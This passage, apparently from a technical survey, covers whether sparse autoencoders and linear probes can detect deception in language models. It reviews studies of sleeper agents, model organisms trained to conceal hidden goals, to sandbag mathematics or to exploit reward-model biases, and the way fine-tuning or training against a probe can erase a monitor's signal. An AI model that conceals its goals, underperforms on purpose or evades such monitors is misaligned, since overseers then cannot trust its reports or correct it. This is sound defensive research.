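Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule compared only decoder directions. About half the entries were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four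 times as many unstable ones.

The entries that matter most to the model's ordinary predictions tend to be reproducible. This only partly reassures an auditor, because a feature that matters in a few conversations has little effect on average prediction. Unstable entries also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, and a hidden goal might show up just as rarely.

The unstable entries weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same part of the activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time, so an entry in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, monitoring the whole shared region instead of single entries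 would not be very informative, because the unstable entries spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the full activation space.

Suppose an auditor reports that feature 4,117, described as "concealing information from the user", fired during a conversation. The number only identifies the feature within that SAE's dictionary, because the order of entries is arbitrary. Anyone with access to the model can still check the calculation. In the simplest SAEs, a feature is a linear probe with negative scores set to zero, so the auditor can publish its weights and others can recompute its score on the same text.

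The auditor can't claim from one SAE that the model itself has a feature for concealing information. With a dictionary like the one for Llama 3 8B, a second auditor using a different seed would have about a 30% chance of finding a match for an average entry. Failing to find one wouldn't refute the first auditor's report, because the second SAE may have divided the same region differently. The first auditor therefore has to test entry 4,117 on labelled lies and honest answers, as they would any other probe. Without that test, its firing is only a reason to investigate further. A report that no deception feature fired is even weaker evidence, because another seed might have produced a deception entry that did.

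Training more SAEs helps if the relevant entry appears occasionally. If it has an independent 25% chance of appearing in each run, the chance that it appears at least once in nine runs is 92% (1 − 0.75⁹). With a 5% chance per run, that falls to 37%.

There is also a way to estimate with less compute which entries would reappear. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted which ones would, using six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 from firing frequency alone. Entries whose directions were closer to their nearest neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to reappear, and this closeness was the best single predictor. The largest model they tested had only 410 million parameters, so an auditor of a frontier model would need to check that the method still works.

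These checks are needed even when an SAE reconstructs activations well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of entries strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

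An auditor can also choose a more reproducible design. In Gerasimov's tests, the original design with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable entries, compared with 10% for TopK at similar sparsity. But it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK, so its dictionary captured less of the model's activity.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Each activation is the sum of its SAE reconstruction and an error, h = ĥ + e. An auditor who reads only the SAE's code can't see anything in e. The auditor can conclude from inactive entries that deception is absent only if the code has an entry for the deception feature and that entry is active whenever the feature is present.

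SAEs are most likely to miss rare features because training minimises the average loss. If a feature of strength s appears on a share p of tokens, leaving it out adds about p·s² to the average squared error. Leaving out a feature that appears on one token in ten million therefore adds 10,000 times less error than leaving out an equally strong one that appears on one in a thousand. When the SAE has too few entries for both, it keeps the common one. The SAE also has few examples of rare features to learn from. In 500 million tokens, a typical amount of training data, the rarer of these two features would appear about 50 times. The features of high concern in Grosse's sketch would probably not appear at all.

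*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs recover known features, using artificial activations made from 3,200 of them. The most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. The paper compared four SAE designs, each with the correct sparsity and as many dictionary entries as there were features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all among the most common. The features were independent of one another, unlike those in a language model, so these percentages may not apply to SAEs trained on language models. But they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features.

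On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or encoder weights were random or kept close to random starting values. The rest of each SAE was still trained. The altered versions scored 0.87 on the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on whether a single dictionary entry could identify a labelled concept. High scores on the usual benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test on a known mechanism in GPT-2 that did separate trained directions from random ones.

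Recent work has measured the unexplained part in several ways:

| Model | Quantity | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, TopK (2026) | Variance of the activations | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (2026) | Squared length of the activations | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2025) | Variance, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | 19% |
| An 18-layer model (2025) | Influence on the output, traced through the layers | 39% |
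| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Prompts without a satisfying explanation | About 75% |

The figures are not comparable because they measure different things, and the last two come from SAE-related tools that approximate the model's computation. The Gemma figure comes from a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to SAEs of different sizes. According to that formula, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 entries to a million reduces the unexplained variance only from about 31% to 22%.

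Even if a sparse autoencoder leaves only a small share of the variance unexplained, that share could include the feature an auditor needs. The survey describes a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's activation most closely tied to the words the model was likely to produce. This part made up only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced it with the same part of another concept's activation, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced all the rest instead.

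Some of what an SAE misses may be recoverable. Engels and colleagues predicted part of the error with a linear function of the activation, and found that larger dictionaries had large errors on many of the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor could therefore flag tokens with unusually large errors as poorly covered by the dictionary. Training on narrower data also helps. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error, with less linear structure, than general-purpose ones. An auditor worried about deceptive agents could train an SAE on agent logs, though it would still miss any feature that never appears in those logs.

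### What SAEs have shown about misaligned models

Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful answer makes it misbehave more broadly. They first found the SAE entries whose activity changed most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one and had a language model grade whether the steered model's behaviour changed.

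Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out two limits of this method. The entries that change most need not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour, and an auditor may not have a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. Their own method needs only the misaligned model. They collect pairs of good and bad completions of the same prompt and estimate how much each entry contributed to each completion:

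δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the entry's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss on the completion changes with the activation, where a lower loss means a more probable completion. If the activation lies 2 units further along d than average, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.3, then δ is 0.6, so resetting the entry to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. One gradient calculation covers all the roughly two million entries, whereas testing them directly would take a separate run of the model for each. For each completion, they average δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the good completion's average from the bad one's.

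They tried this on two models. One was fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information (35 pairs), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). For both models, the 100 entries with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer behaviour than the 100 with the largest activation differences. The same entry ranked first for both. Steering well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

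GPT-5 described the texts that most activated this entry as long-form political argumentation, but described the completions produced by steering with it as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". An auditor searching the usual descriptions for signs of misalignment would probably have overlooked it. However, attribution requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain misconduct an auditor has already seen but can't reveal a goal the model has kept hidden.

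In a small independent study, a researcher looked for SAE entries related to concealment. The model was a Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit biases in its reward model and hide this objective, an open-weight version of a model organism that Anthropic had built for blind audits. The researcher took 3,573 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt, with one reply concealing the objective and the other confessing it. The researcher then averaged the activations over each reply and ran the averages through an SAE. Of the 65,536 entries tested, 43 were significantly more active for the concealing replies after correcting for multiple testing.

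The researcher then ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which has no such objective. One of the 43 entries often fired on openings such as "That's an excellent question", and about half of its difference remained. Another often fired on phrases like "As an AI language model", and an eighth of its difference remained. A third entry showed almost no difference in the original model. Some of the signal therefore came from the wording, and some from what fine-tuning had changed.

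The part due to fine-tuning may not indicate concealment either. The replies came from the organism's training data, so the entries could reflect familiarity with text that the model had been rewarded for preferring. The researcher also ran each reply without the preceding question, so the model was reading a concealing reply rather than deciding to conceal something. The difference disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. A better test would include the question and average only over a reply that the model wrote itself.

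### Features for a whole turn

The 43-feature study also fed averaged activations to an SAE trained on single tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) measured how much error this adds on Qwen-2.5-7B. Their per-token SAE had a relative error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages. Training an SAE directly on the average activation over a turn of conversation reduced the error on averages to 0.097.

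A turn-averaged SAE also gives an auditor much less to read. At 128 active entries per token, a per-token SAE produces up to 64,000 entries for a 500-token reply, while a turn-averaged SAE produces only about 128. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that many per-token entries are about syntax or particular words, which have no bearing on safety. In one example, the model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The per-token SAE produced entries about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE produced one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle.

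Der and colleagues had Claude judge descriptions from the two kinds of SAE on 2,000 turns. Claude preferred the turn-averaged descriptions as the more complete account of a turn in about 80% of direct comparisons. But when it used them to pick out the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the best per-token descriptions. Claude's preference also depended on how they prompted it, and with one format it fell to chance.

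They did not test whether turn-averaged SAEs detect lies. Averaging should help if a deceptive state lasts through most of a reply, but it could hide a brief one. A state present on 5 tokens out of 500 would keep only 1% of its strength in the average.

### Comparison with plain probes

When an auditor can label examples of a concept, a plain probe usually detects it better than an SAE does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for 500 named concepts and found that linear probes and simple differences of means beat SAE entries. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested conditions where SAEs might help, including scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Probes built on SAE entries beat ordinary probes on some datasets but did worse on average in every condition.

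Chess allows a more direct check because the true state of the board is known. In models trained on chess moves, linear probes scored 0.98 at reconstructing the board, while the best SAEs scored 0.85. The activations contained the information, but the SAEs captured less of it than the probes did.

These comparisons cover only concepts that researchers had already chosen. For other concepts, an auditor can use an SAE to find a suspicious entry in its dictionary, collect labelled examples of whatever the entry seems to detect, and train a probe on them. This can improve detection of a feature the SAE has found, but it doesn't help with a feature that has no entry in the dictionary.

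## Does a detector still work after the model has been fine-tuned?

Developers often keep training a model after someone has built a detector for it. They may fine-tune it to refuse more requests, use new tools or suit a particular customer, and any of these steps could also teach it to lie. Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations, so a detector that worked on the earlier version can fail on the new one, even if lies can still be read from the new version's activations.

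### What "still works" can mean

An auditor who says that a detector survives fine-tuning could be making any of three claims:

- A frozen detector, with its old weights and threshold, still separates lies from honest answers. Anyone who monitors a model in daily use relies on this whenever the developer updates it.
- The information is still in the activations, so a refitted detector, trained again on activations from the fine-tuned model, can find it.
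- A detector trained on prompted lies catches the lies that fine-tuning instilled.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Suppose an auditor orders a fine-tuned model to lie about capital cities, records the activations, and trains a probe that detects these lies perfectly. The probe works on the new model for these lies, but it may still miss the model's denial of a hidden goal, because that lie may produce a different internal state. For an audit before release, it matters most that the detector catches lies the model learned in training, because the auditor can refit the detector but has no confirmed examples of those lies.

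### How a probe can fail while the information remains

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. In the original model, two honest answers have the activations (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and two lies have (2, 1) and (2, −1). The second coordinate records something irrelevant, such as whether the answer is formal. A probe that reads the first coordinate and flags positive values as lies classifies all four correctly.

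Fine-tuning might add 5 to the first coordinate of every activation. It might also turn the whole pattern by 90°, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The frozen probe fails in both cases:

| Change | Scores of honest answers | Scores of lies | AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2, −2 | 2, 2 | 1 | Both lies |
| Shift by 5 | 3, 3 | 7, 7 | 1 | Everything |
| Quarter turn | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | One lie, one honest answer |

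After the shift, the probe still ranks every lie above every honest answer, but its old threshold no longer separates them. An auditor can fix this using only honest answers, by raising the threshold until the probe flags few of them. After the quarter turn, the probe measures formality instead of lying, so no threshold helps. A probe refitted to the second coordinate would score the honest answers −2 and the lies 2, so the information is still there, but finding it usually takes new labelled lies.

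Smaller turns do less damage. After a turn of 60°, the frozen probe still gets all four answers right, though one lie scores only 0.13 and one honest answer scores −0.13. If fine-tuning instead set the first coordinate of every activation to zero, each lie would have the same activation as an honest answer, and no probe could tell them apart.

These failures affect test results differently. A pure shift lowers balanced accuracy but not AUROC, while a turn can lower both. If a refitted probe also fails, the information may be gone, or the probe may have learned the wrong thing.

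### What happens to frozen probes

In real models, fine-tuning seems to rotate and shift the representations that probes read more than it erases them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), frozen probes did worse after fine-tuning, but retraining probes on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance. Separately trained safety adapters caused similar damage, so a single unlucky training run doesn't explain it. The damage also depended on the subject of the training. Fine-tuning on privacy hurt the privacy probes most, while safety training left the refusal probe comparatively stable.

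*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that frozen probes for a safety distinction in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, lost about 0.08 to 0.10 in AUROC after the model was trained to refuse harmful requests. Storing the weights at lower precision, without further training, caused no comparable drop. The probes had become worse at ranking examples, so a new threshold would not have restored them. A deception probe could lose more or less than this, because refusal and privacy are different from lying.

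*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that frozen probes can become unreliable as representations drift during fine-tuning. On versions of Qwen3-14B that researchers had fine-tuned to be more honest, linear probes fitted from scratch reached AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on held-out examples, compared with 0.99 on the original model. The training and test examples came from the same set of instructed lies, so the result shows that the information needed to detect those lies survived fine-tuning, but not that a refitted probe would catch other kinds of lie. Training a model against a detector can remove the detector's signal without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

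Deception probes can also perform much worse after training that never involved a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a finding by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that, after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the probes' mean AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 across four models. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

### Repairing a frozen probe without new lies

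One possible repair is to train the probe on how similar each activation is to the activations of fixed reference texts. Rotating the whole space doesn't change these similarities. In the two-coordinate example, the dot product of the two lies is 3 both before and after the quarter turn. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* found that a global version of this method substantially reduced the loss after fine-tuning. A local version helped on the 3-billion-parameter model but made the loss worse on a 7-billion-parameter one.

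Another repair is to learn how the activations moved. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through two models and fitted a map between their residual streams:

h_A ≈ h_B·P + b

Here P is a matrix that can turn and stretch the space, and b is a shift. Fitting them requires no labels. On average across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied to mapped activations from the 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

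If such a map works between two separately trained models, it may well work between two versions of the same model. But a map can work well on average and still fail on particular features. When Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make a model reply in another language, the transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others. There is also little reason to expect a map fitted on ordinary text to be accurate for a state that occurs almost only when the model lies.

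### When refitting misleads

Refitting a probe for each version of a model makes the versions hard to compare, because both the model and the probe have changed. Jayabahu isolated the probe's contribution in his secret-bit game of allies and rivals by keeping Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed. He gave the model 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals.

He trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction, froze it, and tested how well it read the true bit on rival trials under the other 14 instructions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he refitted the probe on ally trials for each instruction, the range was 0.080 to 1.000. The two probes that gave such different results on the same rival trials came from this experiment, where the refitted one scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

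Anyone who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that some instructions made the model hide the truth. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the difference either, since it deceived rivals at almost the same rate under two of the instructions, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The same thing could happen in a comparison before and after fine-tuning, where a fall in the refitted score would look like lost information.

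A frozen probe isn't always more reliable than a refitted one. Jayabahu also took directions trained on both allies and rivals in the version of the game where the prompt states the bit, and applied them to the version where the model has to work the bit out. On a Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning, the frozen direction scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. He recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores side by side before interpreting a difference as a change in the model.

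### Sparse autoencoders after fine-tuning

An auditor who has a sparse autoencoder for the original model may want to reuse it on a fine-tuned version. The activations can look almost unchanged while the autoencoder's readings change a lot. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the same autoencoders before and after. These are the cosine similarities between the two versions for three of the tasks, at layer 22 of 26:

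| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, the activation has rotated by about 16°. If its length stays the same, the difference between the old and new activations is 28% of that length. A deception feature that contributes only 5% of that length could vanish or reverse with little effect on the similarity. The entries also have activation thresholds, so a small movement can switch one on or off. Some of the fall in the codes may therefore come from entries near their thresholds rather than from a change in what the model represents.

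The codes changed less in earlier layers. After the sentence task, their similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.830 at layer 13. If a deception feature is readable at several depths, an earlier layer may be safer for an auditor who can't train a new autoencoder.

Fine-tuning changes some entries much more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and found that the 100 entries that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed entries to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, while doing the same to random entries left it largely intact. So most readings may remain valid after an update, but the entries tied to what the training taught are the least stable. If the training taught a model to conceal something, these could be the entries an auditor wants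 to read.

The researchers also predicted some of the changes by putting worked solutions from the training data into the original model's prompt and recording which dictionary entries responded most. Of the 100 entries that responded most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most during fine-tuning. An auditor who knows the training data could use this method to decide in advance which entries to recheck. The method assumes that each entry keeps roughly the same meaning, and it can't identify a feature that only the fine-tuned model has, because the old dictionary has no entry for it.

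### From prompted lies to trained lies

Early detectors worked very well on models trained to misbehave. Sleeper agents are models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then do something harmful, such as writing vulnerable code. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described linear detectors built from two generic exchanges, one in which the model says yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says no. The detectors had AUROCs above 0.99, although the exchanges contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

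Anthropic explained this success by showing that the sleeper agents' activations strongly and linearly encode whether a prompt will make the model misbehave. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that these models may be too simple a test. The sleeper agents misbehave in response to a trigger in the text, whereas a model may deny a hidden goal without any such cue. Detecting that a model is about to write bad code also differs from detecting that it is lying about itself.

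Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors on 13 models that they had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. The models were versions of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, and the seven behaviours included inventing citations and deliberately getting mathematics questions wrong. The researchers asked each model about its own behaviour and about others it did not have. For example, they asked the models that secretly assume the user's gender whether they knew the user's gender, and whether they knew the user's age or hair colour.

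Two of the detectors were the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the follow-up probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?". The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and classifies the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", so it doesn't use activations. All the medians fell sharply between prompted and trained lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
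|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues retrained every detector for every model, including each fine-tuned one, so the poor results can't come from reusing a direction found before fine-tuning. They trained the detectors on lies the fine-tuned model told when prompted, or on its activations under instructions to deceive, but the detectors still did poorly on the lies that fine-tuning had instilled. A language model that read the model's written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning reveals the hidden belief, which favours that method.

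Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold, which the researchers set to flag 1% of answers to everyday instructions. If the scores of lies and honest answers formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68. But a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers would catch only about 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's 0.52 is roughly the same, so it doesn't mean the probe carried no information.

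The trained lies also differed from the prompted ones in subject, since they were denials of a hidden behaviour rather than wrong answers to trivia questions. To separate the effect of subject from that of fine-tuning, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B the system prompt they had used to build the gender models, and the model told the same kind of lie without fine-tuning.

Even on this prompted version, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector 0.51, so both fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its worse performance on the trained version is consistent with an effect of fine-tuning. The control covers only the gender behaviour and one base model, so it can't show whether the same holds for the other behaviours.

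### Better results on the same models

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on the seven of these models built on Qwen3.6-27B and on their own Bird Labs model. They too refitted the probes for each model, using its activations on their large training set of mostly contextual falsehoods. They compared each model's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals that other models had. They removed the reasoning from the transcript because the model often states its goal there.

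As a baseline, they used the model's self-report. They appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denial and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No." and "Yes." A model that would answer "Yes." in both cases may still give "No." a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer.

| Hidden behaviour | Transformer probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Transformer probe, recall at 2% false positives | Self-report, recall at 2% false positives |
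|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms in mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

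On five of the eight models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. This is good evidence that probes trained without any hidden-goal lies can rank such lies above honest denials. It is weaker evidence for the value of reading activations, because the self-report had about the same median AUROC (0.913, against 0.908 for the probe) and needs only the model's output probabilities. The two methods did well on different models, so an auditor might catch more lies by using both.

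Questions about a model's own goal differ from questions about other goals, so a probe might respond to the topic rather than to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked this with the Bird Labs model, which has its goal only when the prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For free users, the probe separated true denials of that goal from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.745, so something about the question raises the score even when the answer is honest. But at the threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies, the probe flagged only about 2% of the free-tier denials. Unlike the transcript-reading methods, it can mostly distinguish true denials from identically worded false ones.

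Every method did worst on the model that underperforms in mathematics. In its reasoning, this model tends to write that it is trained to underperform, whereas the other models state directly what they do or know. The researchers suspect that this difference makes the probe less accurate. When they had the model answer a mathematics question before asking about its goal, so that the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose on the other seven models, though for some the increase was within the uncertainty. Without that example, the model may not have had its goal in mind when asked about it, in which case its denial might not have been a lie. Auditors can use the same method only if they already suspect a particular behaviour, because they have to know which behaviour to prompt for.

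### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney reports balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65 and Hollinsworth reports AUROCs above 0.90, but these are different measures, so the gap looks larger than it is. Cooney's figures also depend on a threshold set on everyday instructions. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set a threshold, they used each model's own honest answers, and their transformer probe had a median recall of 40% at a false-positive rate of at most 2%. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the 0.65 of Cooney's follow-up probe.

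To compare like with like, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes against honest answers to control questions, as Cooney's team had done. Here the transformer probe's median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the follow-up probe. A real difference therefore remains, and several causes could contribute to it:

| | Follow-up probe (Cooney) | Transformer probe (Hollinsworth) |
|---|---|---|
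| Training data | The model's own answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, mostly by other models |
| Activations read | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens of the last exchange |
| Where it reads | The answer to "did you lie?" | The denial itself |
| Base models tested | Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B only |

The researchers estimated the effect of the probe's design by training single-layer linear probes on their own data. At the four deeper layers, these probes had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86. The design therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap if the linear probe uses the best of these layers, and for all of it if the probe uses the worst. The larger training set and the remaining differences explain at most about 0.11. This upper limit is generous because the researchers picked the best layer using the test results.

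The advantage may come more from reading several layers than from using a flexible probe. In the main test on eight models, linear probes averaged over several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90, close to the transformer probe's 0.91. The more complex transformer probe didn't help in the direct comparison on the mathematics model either, scoring 0.70 against about 0.74 for Cooney's follow-up probe.

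The comparison is also biased towards the newer transformer probe, because Hollinsworth and colleagues left the model's reasoning in the text for this test. Both studies had kept only lies whose reasoning reveals the goal, so the transcript contained evidence contradicting the denial. The transformer probe reads every token and could have detected that contradiction in the text. Its median of 0.91 in the main test, which excluded the reasoning, is better evidence that it detects something the transcript doesn't show.

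### Does the threshold carry over?

Both teams refitted their probes for each model, so their results don't show how well a frozen probe would work on models trained to lie. The activation oracle that Hollinsworth and colleagues used as a cross-check is a closer test. Its developers had trained it to answer questions about the activations of the original Qwen3.6-27B, and it received no further training on the eight fine-tuned versions. When asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully, it ranked lies above honest denials with a median AUROC of 0.94.

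It was harder to decide from the oracle's scores whether a given answer was a lie. The oracle gives a probability that the answer was untruthful, so 0.5 is the natural threshold. Honest answers scored close to 0 on every model, but lies typically scored above 0.5 on only three of the eight. On the other five, an auditor using that threshold would have missed most of the lies, even though the oracle generally scored lies higher than honest answers. This resembles the shift in the two-coordinate example, though the kind of lie may affect the scores as much as the fine-tuning does. The oracle reads all 64 layers at every position and takes far more computation than a probe, so its success doesn't show that a frozen linear probe would work.

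Some thresholds do carry over to lies that a developer's own training produced, such as the false statements that models developed in China make on politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted their probes to each of these models too, but set the thresholds on honest examples from their general training data, at a false-positive rate of 5%. On the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, the transformer and MLP probes caught 86–100% of the false statements and flagged at most 4% of the truthful ones. On the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, both probes also flagged most of the truthful answers.

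On Kimi K3, the transformer and covariance probes caught every false statement with no false alarms, but the linear probe caught only 17%, despite an AUROC of at least 0.98. The truthful answers for each of these models came from only 2 to 22 questions, so the probes may have partly distinguished between questions rather than between truthful answers and lies.

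## Does the model act on the feature that the detector reads?

A detector can separate lies from honest answers by reading a feature that plays no part in producing them. For example, a model might decide to lie in one layer and leave a trace of that decision that no later component uses. A probe could read the trace perfectly, but deleting the trace wouldn't stop the lie. A feature has causal faithfulness if the model uses it to produce a given behaviour. Researchers test this by changing the activations that encode the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes.

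### Three tests for causal use

Ablation removes a feature. If v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the ablated activation is h − (v·h)v. Steering adds the feature instead, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A swap, or interchange intervention, runs the model on two inputs and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. Each test can give a misleading result:

| Test | What a change in behaviour suggests | What else could cause it | Why nothing might change |
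|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The model needed the feature | General damage, or the loss of an overlapping feature | The model has a second copy, or used the feature in an earlier layer |
| Steering | Adding the feature is enough | A push so strong that the activations become abnormal, or an overlapping feature | The strength or the direction is wrong |
| Swap | A difference between the two inputs acts through this part | The copied part carries other differences too | The same difference also travels by another route |

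When features overlap, a vector that reads one feature cleanly can also change another when used for steering. This happens even in the two-neuron layer that writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) reads "cat" without interference from "happy", but it equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so steering with it adds two units of "cat" and removes one of "happy". A forum discussion, *The best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*, credits Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) with naming this mismatch the predict/control discrepancy. If steering with a probe's vector fails, the researcher may have needed a different vector for the same feature.

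Showing that a model acts on a feature also doesn't show that the feature represents deception. If researchers removed the information that the user is an enterprise customer from the Bird Labs model's activations, the model would probably stop making its recommendations, and false denials would no longer be needed. A probe that reads "enterprise customer" could therefore pass an ablation test without reading a representation of deception.

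### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) made this point about grammar before researchers built deception probes. It studied BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. To erase a grammatical property, the researchers deleted the directions of one linear probe after another, as Boxo and colleagues later did for deception, and then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The unaltered model was right about 94% of the time in the main test because the word was visible in the input.

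| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing random directions shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from removing directions of any kind, which for parts of speech is only a small share. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained the layers after the deletion. Accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing labels caused the drop.

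A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would hurt performance.

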